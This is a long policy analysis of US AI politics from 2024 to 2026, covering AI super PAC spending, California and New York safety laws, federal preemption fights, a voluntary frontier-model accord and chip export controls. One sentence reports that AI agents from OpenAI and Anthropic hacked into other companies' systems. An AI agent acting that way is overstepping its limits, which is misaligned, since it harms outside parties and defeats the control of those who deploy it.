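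Critics see a conflict of interest even without proof of favoritism. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, was one of the companies that agreed in 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son and a partner at 1789 Capital, led that firm's investment in the company. The Bulletin calls this a red flag, though it doesn't report that he intervened.

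Supporters of such appointments argue that the government needs people who know how modern technology works. Christian Brose of Anduril, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, has described watching soldiers juggle a dozen chat windows and copy information between machines by hand. Someone who has built good software would see at once what was wrong. Many people with that experience have worked for companies that sell to the government, so a strict ban on appointing them would leave officials more dependent on vendors' sales staff.

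Industry doesn't have all the expertise, however. Lauren Dailey, an Army purchasing officer, spotted the clause on production orders in the 500-page defense act for 2016. An investor's knowledge helps in judging whether a drone works or a software contract is badly written. It helps much less in deciding how large the drone budget should be or how strict AI rules should be, and the investor's own money is at stake in those decisions.

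### Leading the Future and its opponents

Most voters will never read Sankar's theses, but they do see campaign advertising. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future. As a super PAC, it may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In a launch statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its central demand is a single federal framework in place of separate state laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, The Next Web (2026) reports. The group spends through one affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

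Its announced totals are much higher than its reported ones. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Two months later, OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted just over $75 million in federal filings (WYSU, 2026). The difference may be pledges, or money for a nonprofit arm that doesn't report its donors to the election commission.

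Four people gave nearly all of that $75 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million together, according to Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group. NOTUS also lists Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir cofounder, among the donors. Leading the Future shares donors and arguments with defense tech, but most of its money comes from investors in general-purpose AI, not weapons makers.

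Supporters of stronger AI safeguards have money too. Public First, a rival network, launched some months later. Anthropic reported giving $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its money on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. By late June, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups favoring light regulation, according to a tally in Fortune (2026). A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, has the support of OpenAI employees who want tighter rules than their company's president does.

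### Paying influencers to talk about China

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, pays for advertising about issues rather than candidates and doesn't have to name its donors. At its launch it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. The organizers told Axios they would challenge misinformation from groups trying to undermine "the nation's ability to lead".

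In May 2026 Wired reported that the campaign was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and present China's as a threat. The brief encouraged them to discuss how China's progress could endanger Americans' jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the report, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

Only one of those three subjects is military. Many Americans already worry that AI will take their jobs, and the brief linked that worry to Chinese AI, although an American model can replace an office worker just as well. The brief also differs from the concession claim, because a viewer could come away convinced that Chinese AI is dangerous without hearing any reason why a state shouldn't require safety tests. Such messages may still help the industry, because people who think of AI as a contest with China may be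 more patient with American companies. Even viewers who learned that Build American AI had paid for a post couldn't look up who funded the group.

### The primaries

In most congressional seats, one party is almost certain to win in November, so its primary decides who goes to Congress. A few hundred thousand dollars can matter a good deal in a primary when the candidates are unknown.

In March, candidates backed by Leading the Future won three Republican primaries in safe seats in Texas and North Carolina, and the group called them future "champions for innovation in Congress", according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). One of them, Jessica Steinmann, also had President Trump's endorsement, so it's hard to say how much the group's $500,000 helped. Two weeks later, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions in Illinois and "lost often", according to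 Fortune (2026). Their advertisements and fliers only occasionally dealt with technology. Leading the Future nevertheless counted Illinois among its successes, according to Fox News. Both accounts can be right, because the group backed several candidates in the state and some of the money spent on losing campaigns came from cryptocurrency companies.

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had lost one race out of eleven. The two groups have opposite aims, yet both won more than 90 percent of the time, so they were probably choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

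The two networks backed opposite sides in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future didn't celebrate. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, took its silence to mean that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It may also have found little to celebrate in Lasher's views. Bores told Sledge that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

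### The November elections

The super PACs then became cautious. Sledge found that, a few days before the election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become, mainly because of data centers and fears about jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

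It spent heavily in only one competitive race, backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Other AI money went to competitive seats in smaller amounts. Molly White, who tracks political spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries, listed the results in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The table shows the results of the races where AI groups had spent money.

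| Race | AI groups' spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 to $4.8 million for the Republican | Republican lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for the Republican | Republican lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican | Republican lost |
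| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Republican lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Republican lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican won |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for the Republican | Republican lost |
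| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for the Republican | Republican lost |

Party affiliation explains these results better than AI policy does. Republicans lost eight of the nine races, whether their funding came from supporters or opponents of regulation. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own candidate lost in Alabama, and it had already lost its most expensive race in New York. Stan reports that voters judged the industry more directly when they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

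White counts $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side, but those totals include cryptocurrency money. More than $64 million of it went to a single Senate race in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry failed to stop Sherrod Brown. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats in the whole election cycle.

The industries prefer to quote their overall win rates. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was 91 percent, but it would have won most of those races without spending anything. White thinks the small gifts to candidates who are certain to win are meant to reward loyalty as well as improve the statistics. In July, Leading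 the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described its aim as building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Safe seats suit that aim, since their occupants tend to stay in Congress for a long time. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

There is little sign that the warning about China won votes. Leading the Future included it in its launch statement, and Build American AI reportedly included it in a brief to influencers, but candidates mostly argued about data centers and jobs. The Kansas advertisement by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, promoted AI and tried to make voters afraid of a domestic opponent, warning that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit".

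### From money to votes

A donor's wishes and a lawmaker's actions often match, and it is hard to know why. Other transactions are a good example because advocates word their requests for them so consistently. Schmidt recommended them in 2018 and 2019. In 2023, Sankar urged the Pentagon in Senate testimony to use them more, and a coalition of software companies told the Senate Armed Services Committee the same thing. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz promoted them again, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way of buying software. But by then officials had been relying on them increasingly for a decade. The companies may have sped up the change, or they may have been asking for something officials already wanted.

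Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, who opposes much of this deregulation, told Military Times that donations don't translate into contracts in any straightforward way. A donation followed by a favorable decision isn't enough to prove that a vote changed. Proof might be a lawmaker who reversed a public position soon after meeting a lobbyist, or a bill that copied a company's draft.

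Some influence would not show up even in complete records. White argues that super PACs have power in Congress mainly because lawmakers fear them. If that fear keeps a lawmaker from introducing a bill, there is no vote to study. Nobody has a list of the legislators who gave in to pressure, but those who resisted are easier to find. For example, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He then won a state Senate race in which he attacked AI super PACs.

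The records are incomplete. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Neither Build American AI nor Public First Action, which campaigns for AI companies to be more open, has to reveal its donors.

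## Has the argument stopped AI safety laws?

Bills leave better evidence of influence than campaign donations do, because their amendments are recorded and the officials who sign or reject them usually publish their reasons. Opponents of regulation have invoked China in most of the large American fights over AI safety rules since 2024, with mixed results. California's governor vetoed one major bill, but he didn't mention China. Two states passed weaker laws in 2025, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring states from regulating AI. The argument has had the most success in the White House, which still relies on voluntary commitments for frontier models.

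### SB 1047 and the governor's reasons

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered only models that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut down any copy still in their possession. The version under debate that summer also required an outside auditor and a risk statement signed under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could seek a penalty of 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill did not require a license to train or release a model.

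Fortune (2024) reported in July that the bill's opponents claimed it would, among other things, let China take the lead in AI. In August the investors' trade association, NVCA (2024), warned that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI". The most detailed attack was a 14-page letter to Wiener from Andreessen Horowitz (2024). On the second page, the firm says that Chinese companies are "rapidly catching up", which makes this "the worst time" for new burdens. It cites one newspaper article as evidence. The firm then makes seven objections, on startups, criminal penalties, liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown rule and open-source models. It mentions China only once more, as one of the places developers might move to.

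The firm also argued that the bill would soon cover startups, but part of its case rested on a misreading. It said three existing models, GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, were above a limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. According to the bill text quoted in the firm's own letter, that limit applied to the computing used to modify a model the bill already covered, and all three were original models. Wiener said that no public model had yet reached 10^26 operations, the threshold for original models. The firm had a better point about the trend. It cited an estimate that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a model at half the threshold has a successor above it within about six months. But the bill would still have exempted any company that couldn't spend $100 million on a single model.

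Wiener (2024) had already answered many of these objections in an open letter to the firm and to Y Combinator, which funds startups. Wiener wrote that the large laboratories had publicly promised to do the same safety tests, so a law would only make them keep that promise when their leaders or competitive pressures changed. If the laboratories were already doing the tests, the bill would hardly slow them, but it would also add little safety until one wanted to stop.

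Wiener didn't discuss China, but he replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. If so, a Chinese company selling a large model to Californians would have had the same duties as OpenAI, and an American company could not have escaped the bill by moving abroad if it wanted to keep its Californian customers. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the Constitution would stop California from regulating conduct elsewhere. Even if Wiener was right, a Chinese developer could have escaped the bill by training its model for less than $100 million or by staying out of the Californian market.

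In August the Assembly amended the bill, removing the perjury provision among other things. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objects mainly that the bill sorts models by size and cost. He writes that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objects that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic uses. He does not mention China. He uses the word "race" once, about the effort to regulate AI, and he brings up national security to say that California has a role in regulating AI's effects on it.

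Read literally, Newsom's main reason for the veto was nearly the opposite of the investors' objection. They said that the bill would cover too many developers, while he said that it covered too few kinds of model. A year later he signed a law that also applies only to the largest developers, so his objection to size thresholds was probably not his only reason. Twelve days before the veto, at a technology conference, he had expressed concern about a chilling effect on AI developers, especially open-source ones, which is close to the investors' economic argument. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, calls the firm's campaign "a winning crusade". The firm may well have helped defeat the bill, but its warning about China does not appear in the governor's stated reasons.

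### The Senate refuses to stop the states

The next dispute was over whether states could regulate AI. In March 2025, several companies asked for federal preemption of state laws in their comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with federal testers in return for relief from state laws. It said this would keep China from benefiting from the burden that state rules put on American firms. Abiri quotes Google as describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

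Concern about competition with China doesn't have to mean support for preempting state AI laws. Fifty sets of rules may cost companies more than one, but a strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. A company that cites the race with China to argue for light regulation also has to argue that the federal law should be lenient.

In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised the idea at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". According to PBS, supporters said that a patchwork of state laws was hurting American companies' ability to compete with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz that it would be hard to comply with 50 sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the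 ban was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, among others, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it.

A budget bill has to concern money, so the Senate's version tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funds, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. Some rural-state Republicans already objected because they liked their own states' AI laws, and now they also saw popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). Inside Privacy reports that the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states.

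Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the Senate's harsher critics of Beijing, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. She then abandoned it and sponsored the amendment to remove the ban, which passed 99 to 1 early on July 1, with Cruz voting for it. Afterward, his list of those who had "hated the moratorium", reported in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, included China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader but not the Republican governors who had also opposed it.

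The 99-1 vote exaggerates how badly the argument failed. By the time senators voted, the deal had collapsed and nobody gained anything by defending the ban. A few days earlier, the five-year version had looked possible. Still, even Blackburn, who worried about China, ended up opposing it. One reason is that most of the laws the ban threatened seem to have little to do with military competition with China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, named laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. Blackburn spoke for children and for entertainers whose voices and likenesses AI can copy.

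### An order where a law had failed

Three weeks after the vote, the White House published the AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Its opening, which Chiang reproduces, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance as a matter of national security because global competitors are racing to exploit the same technologies. The plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. It also called for testing frontier models for national security risks, so even the administration's version of the race argument left room for some safety work.

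That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, where an argument about China might have fit better. They gave up in early December, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. The order says the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some of their broadband money, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override state laws.

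The president can't repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depends on judges, grants and Congress. The order also said that the proposed federal law shouldn't override state rules on child safety, one of the subjects that had reduced Republican support for the moratorium. In 2026 the White House proposed a legislative framework that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted it.

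### The laws that passed: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York passed AI safety laws anyway. Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and notify the state of serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

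The biggest change from SB 1047 is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. It has no shutdown requirement and no penalties that grow with a model's computing cost. Lawmakers also dropped an independent audit requirement that was in an earlier draft of SB 53. Companies must document their practices and tell the government when something goes wrong, and it's difficult to argue that this concedes months to China.

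New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future later spent millions to keep out of Congress, sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The agreed version dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and moved much closer to California's law. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is stricter than California's 15 days.

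Opponents did not stop either law, but both states removed the parts that could have delayed a release, which are also the parts the race argument applies to best. The cuts would be good evidence of the argument's influence if lawmakers had given China as the reason for them. But the cuts also match older complaints about liability and cost, and a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with her state's technology firms could have made the same cuts.

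### 2026: review by consent

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary 30-day reviews of new AI models. It was the White House's first move toward oversight of frontier models in his second term. Three months later, advocacy groups were still asking him to publish the framework for these reviews. In their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they object that the process is confidential.

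Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

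On June 8 Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar, warned on Fox Business that the United States could lose its lead over China through overregulation. He put that lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If a developer waited the full 30 days with every model, its customers would get each one a month late, which would shorten a lead of that size by between a ninth and a sixth, measured by the models on sale. That loss isn't trivial, but it wouldn't grow with each release, and the company's researchers could work on the next model while they waited. If the government got access to the models during the review, its own agencies might not lose any time.

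By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Senators were negotiating a bill that would put a legal duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

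President Trump chose a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on September 29 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, and said they would work to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, he vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

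The signatories disagreed about what came next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but didn't say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times.

Neither Basu nor The Straits Times quotes Trump as mentioning China at the signing, although Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. According to The Straits Times, some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, received in 2025 came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million. The voluntary approach therefore has at least two explanations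 besides fear of China, namely that Trump likes the industry and that the industry helps fund his politics.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Wiener won the House seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

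On December 7, the first day of the California legislature's new session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with the support of the attorney general, Rob Bonta. Large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent checks, on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and serving customers. The state would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The wider package of bills includes a proposed temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

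The race argument applies much better to this bill than to any of the earlier ones. SB 1047 might have slowed developers as a side effect, and SB 53 barely slows them, but Becker's bill limits their speed on purpose, so its supporters can't answer that the burden is light. They would have to argue that slowing down is worthwhile even if China doesn't, or that China would slow down too.

### The same phrases in official texts

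Investors, companies and officials have used similar language in these fights. The table puts some of it in order.

| Date | Speaker or text | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Chinese companies "rapidly catching up" | Oppose SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | NVCA | The bill could undermine "America's global leadership in AI" | Oppose SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Trump's first AI measures | Safeguards threaten "American technological leadership" | Undo Biden's AI policy |
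| March 2025 | OpenAI | A Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Win relief from state laws |
| July 2025 | Cantwell | A federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" | Keep state laws |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance | Remove rules that slow AI |
| December 2025 | Order on state laws | A race with adversaries for supremacy | Challenge state laws |
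| June 2026 | Sacks | A lead of six to nine months | Oppose overregulation |

The dates don't support the idea that officials simply repeated investors' arguments. Trump signed an order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI in 2019, four years before Andreessen's essay, and the national commission on AI was writing about competition with China by 2021. In 2025 the new administration had also taken its position before the companies wrote in. Abiri quotes Vice President J.D. Vance's warning in Paris, in February, that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. By March, a company that wanted something from the White House had good reason to use the same language. Both sides also talk about leadership, as Cantwell did when she celebrated the survival of state laws.

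The December 2025 order contains the closest match, a statement that a patchwork of 50 sets of rules is especially hard on startups. Andreessen Horowitz made that argument against SB 1047, and it was the theme of the firm's Little Tech Agenda. It is less typical of OpenAI or Google, which can afford lawyers. The order also assigned the drafting of the proposed federal law partly to Sacks's office. An investor who had long made this argument was therefore helping to write policy, which explains the resemblance better than any letter or essay does. Trump may also have hired him because of his views.

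### Patchwork, party and cost

Companies have a reason to dislike state laws that is unrelated to China. A firm with customers in every state has to track every state's rules, and Reason counted nearly 1,000 state AI bills pending in mid-2025. If that were the whole problem, companies should accept a demanding federal law that preempts state laws, which is roughly what both the Obernolte-Trahan draft and the Senate draft offer. Supporting either draft would show that a company mainly wants uniform rules rather than fewer rules, and wanting preemption without the audits would show the opposite.

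Party politics explains some of the outcomes, though less clearly than in the midterms. Cruz attacked blue states for trying to mandate "woke AI", but 17 Republican governors opposed his ban. In California, a Democratic governor vetoed a Democrat's bill after Democrats in Congress urged him to. Some members of both parties want their own states to keep the power to regulate, and on July 1, 2025, that preference outweighed both pressure from the president's advisers and the warning about China.

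Complaints about cost and liability explain more of the specific changes than warnings about China do. They fill most of the letter from Andreessen Horowitz, and they concern the provisions that later disappeared, such as the perjury statement, the audits and the large penalties. Officials usually gave similar reasons. In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House says that the December order protects innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime", a reason that would apply even without competition from China.

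## Why does the same threat lead to opposite views on chip exports?

In debates over AI safety laws, people who warned about China usually wanted lighter rules. On chip exports, people on both sides use the same warning. Some want Washington to keep American AI chips out of China because they think Chinese developers would use them to catch up. Others want American companies to sell there because they think Chinese companies will otherwise learn to make good chips themselves. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what kind of race the two countries are in.

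### How the controls work

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covered computers containing those chips, as the bureau explains in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Companies need a license to sell a covered chip to China.

The rules identify chips by performance, measured mainly as "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed mattered because developers split the training of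 a large model among many chips, which constantly pass results to one another.

Nvidia responded by making two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower connections than the originals but computed about as fast. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the bureau restricted those too.

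The bureau did so in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which dropped connection speed from the test and added "performance density", a chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters. A chip that scored below 4,800 could now be covered if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 score in the first rule and the 3.2 density in the second.

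The H20 did arithmetic at about 15 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H200, a contemporary chip. But Nvidia gave it very fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for that purpose. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, worth almost $18 billion by Epoch AI's count, before Washington intervened again. When a published threshold measures only some of what makes a chip useful, a company can design a chip that stays under the threshold and is still useful.

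### Two administrations, several reversals

| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Restricts the A100, H100 and similar chips |
| October 2023 | Biden | Restricts the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Biden | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Biden | Announces a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | Trump | Requires a license for the H20 |
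| May 2025 | Trump | Declines to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Trump | Allows H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Trump | Opens a path for H200 sales |
| November 2026 | Trump | Restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad |

When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China would not get America's best chips. He wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 for a 25 percent share. These payments don't resolve the security objection, because they don't make the chips less useful to a rival.

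The H200 wasn't obsolete. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips mostly used chips of the H200's generation, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argued against selling the H200 to China. In January 2026, the administration reopened the path for those sales while Congress was trying to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the two moves sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted.

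Diplomacy explains some of the disagreement. On the day of the November 2026 rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on one of Nvidia's customers to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A government that thought chips would decide the future of the free world would be unlikely to delay restrictions on them to keep relations calm.

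### Smuggled chips

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that the company had followed the rules.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best public estimate of chip smuggling into China, measured in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its arithmetic speed. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each was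 likely to sell.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Two known cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

Trade records support the larger picture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells data to investors, finds a much larger gap for 2026 and estimates that at least $11 billion of servers are involved. The trade category includes ordinary servers, but the average price of about $350,000 to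 $450,000 per machine suggests AI hardware.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until recently, a Chinese company could also legally use restricted chips remotely. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Beijing could therefore use a chip in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about a million H100-equivalents this way, more than from any other source, although it calls this its least certain figure.

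The bureau changed its position in a 132-page rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries abroad count as Chinese if their ultimate parent is. The limit is a total score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

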